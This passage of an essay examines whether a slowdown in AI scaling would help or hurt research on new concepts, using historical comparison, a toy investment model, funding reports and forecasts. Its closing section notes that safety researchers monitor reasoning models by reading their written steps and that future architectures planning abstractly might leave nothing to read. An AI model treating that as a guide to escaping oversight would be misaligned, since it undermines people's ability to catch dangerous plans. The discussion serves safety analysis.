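The timing limits how much of neural networks' success can be attributed to the bust. Researchers revived neural networks in the mid-1980s, while expert systems were still booming, and they became dominant only with AlexNet in 2012, about 25 years after DARPA abandoned its vehicle. They needed far more data and computing power first. The bust may well have helped them by discrediting expert systems, but anyone judging AI's progress ten years later would have called it a setback.

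### How far the comparison holds today

AI companies now have paying customers, which the laboratories of the 1970s lacked. If models stopped improving, people would keep paying for the existing ones, so a complete collapse is less likely. But revenue doesn't cover the spending. Világgazdaság's figures for OpenAI in 2026, $35 billion in revenue and up to $45 billion in cash burned, imply that it could spend about $80 billion. If it could spend only its revenue, it would have to cut that by more than half.

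Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told the Guardian that AI could hit a wall, though he considers this unlikely. He said it could cause a financial crash, since many investors expect advances to continue at the current pace. *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, by Landymore, also quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who believes "nothing short of AGI" could justify companies' proposed investments. The analyst Benedict Evans is less worried, pointing out that the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year and that generative AI can be a big business without AGI. His comparison is less reassuring now that capital spending on AI has passed that figure and is approaching $1 trillion a year.

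A bust today would at least leave useful equipment behind. The 1980s boom paid for expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of symbolic AI, and these were little use for training neural networks. Today's chips can train many kinds of network, so researchers with unusual ideas could rent them cheaply until they became outdated. But many of the most experienced researchers now work for companies and don't have the permanent university posts that kept people in AI through the 1990s.

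### A model of one firm's choice

A simple model with invented numbers shows why it matters so much whether budgets hold. A firm spends x units of money on scaling and y units on the search for new concepts, and earns:

return = a × ln(x) + 15 × (1 − e^(−y/50))

The number a measures how much scaling earns. Search has diminishing returns too, and can never earn the firm more than 15. The firm divides its budget by comparing what one more unit would earn in each use. If it puts its whole budget B into scaling, the last unit earns about a/B. The first unit spent on search would earn 15/50, or 0.3, so the firm spends on search only if a/B is below 0.3.

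Suppose a is 40 and the budget is 100. The last unit spent on scaling earns 0.4, so nothing goes to the search. If a halves and the budget stays the same, that unit earns only 0.2, and the firm moves about 13 units to the search, at which point the last unit spent on each earns the same. But if investors respond by halving the budget too, the firm buys only the most useful scaling, so the last unit earns 0.4 again and the search gets nothing.

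When *a* is 20, the firm stops searching once its budget falls below about 67. A drop to that level is a much smaller cut than OpenAI would need to make if revenue were its only source of funding.

### Ideas that rivals can copy

The 15 in the model is what the firm can earn from new concepts, which may be much less than the concepts are worth. Google published the Transformer, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. DeepSeek took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning models. A rival that copies an idea avoids paying for the failed attempts that came before it, and can then compete away the inventor's profits. Copying a larger training run is harder because the rival has to buy its own compute. A firm can keep an idea secret to protect its profits, but then other researchers can't build on it.

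Suppose everyone else gains twice as much from the firm's search as the firm does, so the search is worth up to 45 in total. For simplicity, suppose also that scaling is worth only what the firm earns from it.

| Case | a | Budget | Firm spends on search | Best amount for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling pays well | 40 | 100 | 0 | 26 |
| Returns halve, budget holds | 20 | 100 | 13 | 45 |
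| Returns halve, budget falls by a quarter | 20 | 75 | 3.5 | 32 |
| Returns and budget both halve | 20 | 50 | 0 | 18 |

In every case, the firm searches less than would be best for everyone. When returns and budget both halve, that best amount of search falls from 26 units to 18, although its share of the budget rises from 26% to 36%. A slowdown could therefore raise the share of spending that goes to new ideas while reducing the total work done on them.

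The model assumes that the firm knows what its search for a new concept will return, but nobody knows that when the concept may not exist. It also describes a firm that could scale instead, whereas a start-up whose founders care only about new concepts would keep looking until its money ran out.

### Bets that investors have already placed

Investors backed several start-ups of this kind while scaling was still working. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024, and investors valued it at about $32 billion the following year, although it had no product. In July 2026, Nvidia took a stake in SSI, which *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) describes as substantial. SSI says the money will let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months.

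Nvidia and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) did not say how much Nvidia had invested. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* cites a report of several billion dollars, on top of more than $3 billion that SSI had raised earlier. Webrazzi's *Nvidia, Ilya Sutskever’ın yapay zeka girişimi Safe Superintelligence’a 5 milyar dolar yatırım* (2026) puts the investment at $5 billion. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion, at least $1 billion less than the sum of Webrazzi's figure and the earlier funding.

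SSI reveals little about its research, which Sutskever says concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest only after a rare look at that research. Sutskever told the press that he had research worth scaling and that a big Nvidia computer would let him scale it. So even a leading advocate of new ideas wants ten times the compute to pursue his own. If Globes is right, his first product may also be a language model.

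LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building the kind of world models he favours. According to Transformer, such models might eventually handle abstract goals as well as physical ones, for example by breaking down entry into a new market into smaller and smaller steps. Most other start-ups looking beyond language models work on world models or reinforcement learning, as Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab does, though at least one won't say what it is doing. Large companies are exploring these ideas too. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world".

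These investments are evidence against the claim that scaling deprives every other approach of funding, but they are small compared with spending on scaling. SSI's reported $7 billion, raised over about two years, is roughly a seventh of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026 alone.

It is unclear whether the start-ups would gain or lose from a slowdown. Disappointment with language models would strengthen their case, but some of their backers would have less to invest, such as Nvidia, which earns its money by selling chips to companies that are scaling. The Insider cites an April 2026 press report that investors had begun to question OpenAI's valuation and that a planned $100 billion deal between OpenAI and Nvidia had shrunk considerably.

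### Better algorithms could raise spending on compute

If someone found a better method, companies might respond by buying more compute. Epoch AI gives two reasons why. The first, which it calls the performance effect, is that a better algorithm gets more out of each large training run, which makes such runs more attractive. The second is a substitution effect, in which customers buy more AI as it gets cheaper and better, especially where it can replace something else they pay for, such as labour. After DeepSeek released its cheap models, many people instead expected companies to buy fewer chips, since they would need less compute for the same result.

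When the price of an AI service falls, total spending on it depends on how much more customers buy. If the price halves and customers buy three times as much, they spend 50% more, but if they buy only 40% more, they spend 30% less.

Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Better algorithms therefore don't prevent spending from rising, but they may not have caused the increase, because investors had other reasons to spend more. A less encouraging precedent is spending on computers in general, which grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI expects AI spending to avoid a similar decline if AI can replace workers, because wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6%.

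The essay accepts that the conclusion reverses if progress in deep learning stalls. During a slowdown, a cheaper way of doing what models already do would probably reduce spending on compute. For example, if everyone who wanted a chatbot had one and chatbots had stopped improving, a method that halved the compute they needed would mainly halve what firms spent on it. A concept that made scaling worthwhile again would raise *a* in the model above, and firms would move money from the search for new concepts back into scaling.

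### Whether poorer developers would catch up

Falling returns might help new ideas in another way, by narrowing the gap between rich and poor developers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with one who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much every year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). Their loss follows a scaling law with a floor of 1.7:

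loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the compute each developer uses, multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since the start. If $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP in the first year, the formula gives these results:

| Years | Rich developer's spending | Rich developer's loss | Poor developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
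| 10 | $340 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks as both developers approach the floor. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, it would peak after about ten years.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of its five authors with the earlier paper, argues that the answer depends on what we measure. Scores with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, eventually converge, but measures without one may not. Suppose a model fails a task if it gets any step wrong. With a 1% error rate per step, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and with a 0.5% error rate, a 138-step task. An improvement of half a percentage point on single steps therefore lets it do tasks twice as long with the same chance of success.

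The developer with less money also needs access to good algorithms, so it would catch up more slowly if they were kept secret. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what a model learns.

If the gap did close, more groups could try unusual ideas on models close to the best available. But as Fogelson and colleagues point out, companies would have less reason to pay for expensive models if a lead that cost billions soon disappeared. The table assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year, but many of those improvements come from companies that hope to profit from staying ahead.

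### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how long a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve as labs use more compute for experiments. If growth in both kinds of compute halved, the horizon would grow half as fast, doubling every 14 months instead of every seven.

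They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay grows with task length and required reliability because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

These delays come from slower growth in compute, with returns to compute unchanged. In another version of the forecast, each proportional increase in compute also lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. The delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability then rises from two years to seven. This version is closer to what would happen if diminishing returns and shrinking budgets arrived together.

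The evidence for the model is limited. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the horizon grew fairly steadily with training compute, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues estimated many of those horizons from benchmark scores and don't consider the test decisive. The forecast also assumes that AI can't rapidly improve its own algorithms without more compute.

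The model assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, so it can't test whether researchers would find better ideas once scaling yielded less. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes the result, and halving compute growth still cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%. But that calculation doesn't allow for researchers switching to more promising ideas.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. In the model, if compute growth slowed from fourfold a year to twofold, algorithms would have to improve sevenfold a year to keep the horizon growing at its old rate. They would improve only about 1.9-fold, because laboratories' experiments would also grow more slowly. For the displacement argument to be right, new concepts would have to raise that rate to more than sevenfold.

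### What to research, and who should pay

Lu and colleagues want institutions to protect a variety of research because nobody can predict which idea will lead to the next breakthrough. They recommend "taxing concentration rather than exploration" and shifting reviewing power from the most prolific authors to people with novel ideas. Several major AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation of 100 scientists, five of them prolific, Lu and colleagues found that this rule made accepted papers cluster around a few established tastes. They chose the simulation's settings by hand and present it only as an illustration, so conferences have reason to check whether the effect occurs in practice. Hooker's complaint that scaling has marginalized universities also supports spreading research more widely.

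More variety won't help much if researchers can't afford to test their best ideas. Governments could provide public computing for these tests. If Barnett's trend holds, a typical innovation in 2028 would need a thousand H100s for about a month, which would cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million at Denain and Wu's prices. A public fund of $1 billion a year could pay for roughly 450 to 900 such projects annually, or only two frontier training runs at today's prices. Public funding can disappear for political reasons, as MIT and Stanford found in the 1970s.

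Sutton's advice to work on general methods that improve with scale is sound if compute keeps growing. But companies already have strong reasons to pay for improvements to their next model. Public money would make more difference where companies can't keep the profits, mainly in research on new concepts that rivals could copy.

A sensible programme would begin with weaknesses that larger models haven't overcome, especially the inability to learn from little data or keep learning on the job. Researchers could try many methods on small models, test each at several sizes and publish the failures so that others don't repeat them. Methods whose advantage grew with model size would then get time on larger machines. Some of the money should fund long appointments instead of compute, because neural network research survived its unpopular years through people who kept working on it.

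### Slower progress and safety

Some people would welcome a slowdown even if nothing replaced scaling. Researchers would have more time to understand and monitor present models before more dangerous ones arrived, and governments more time to make rules. But if poorer developers caught up in the meantime, many more developers could build systems with dangerous abilities that only a few companies have today. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that for abilities like these, restrictions on chips would only delay a rival.

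Others worry more about what would follow the slowdown, because current safety methods may not work on a new kind of system. Safety researchers have designed many of their methods for language models. For example, they can read the steps a reasoning model writes before it answers, which gives them some chance of noticing a dangerous plan. A system that planned in abstract descriptions like those in LeCun's designs might leave nothing to read, and one that kept learning after release could behave differently from the version they had tested. If someone discovered such an approach while data centres were full of idle chips, developers could scale it up before anyone knew how to check that it was safe.
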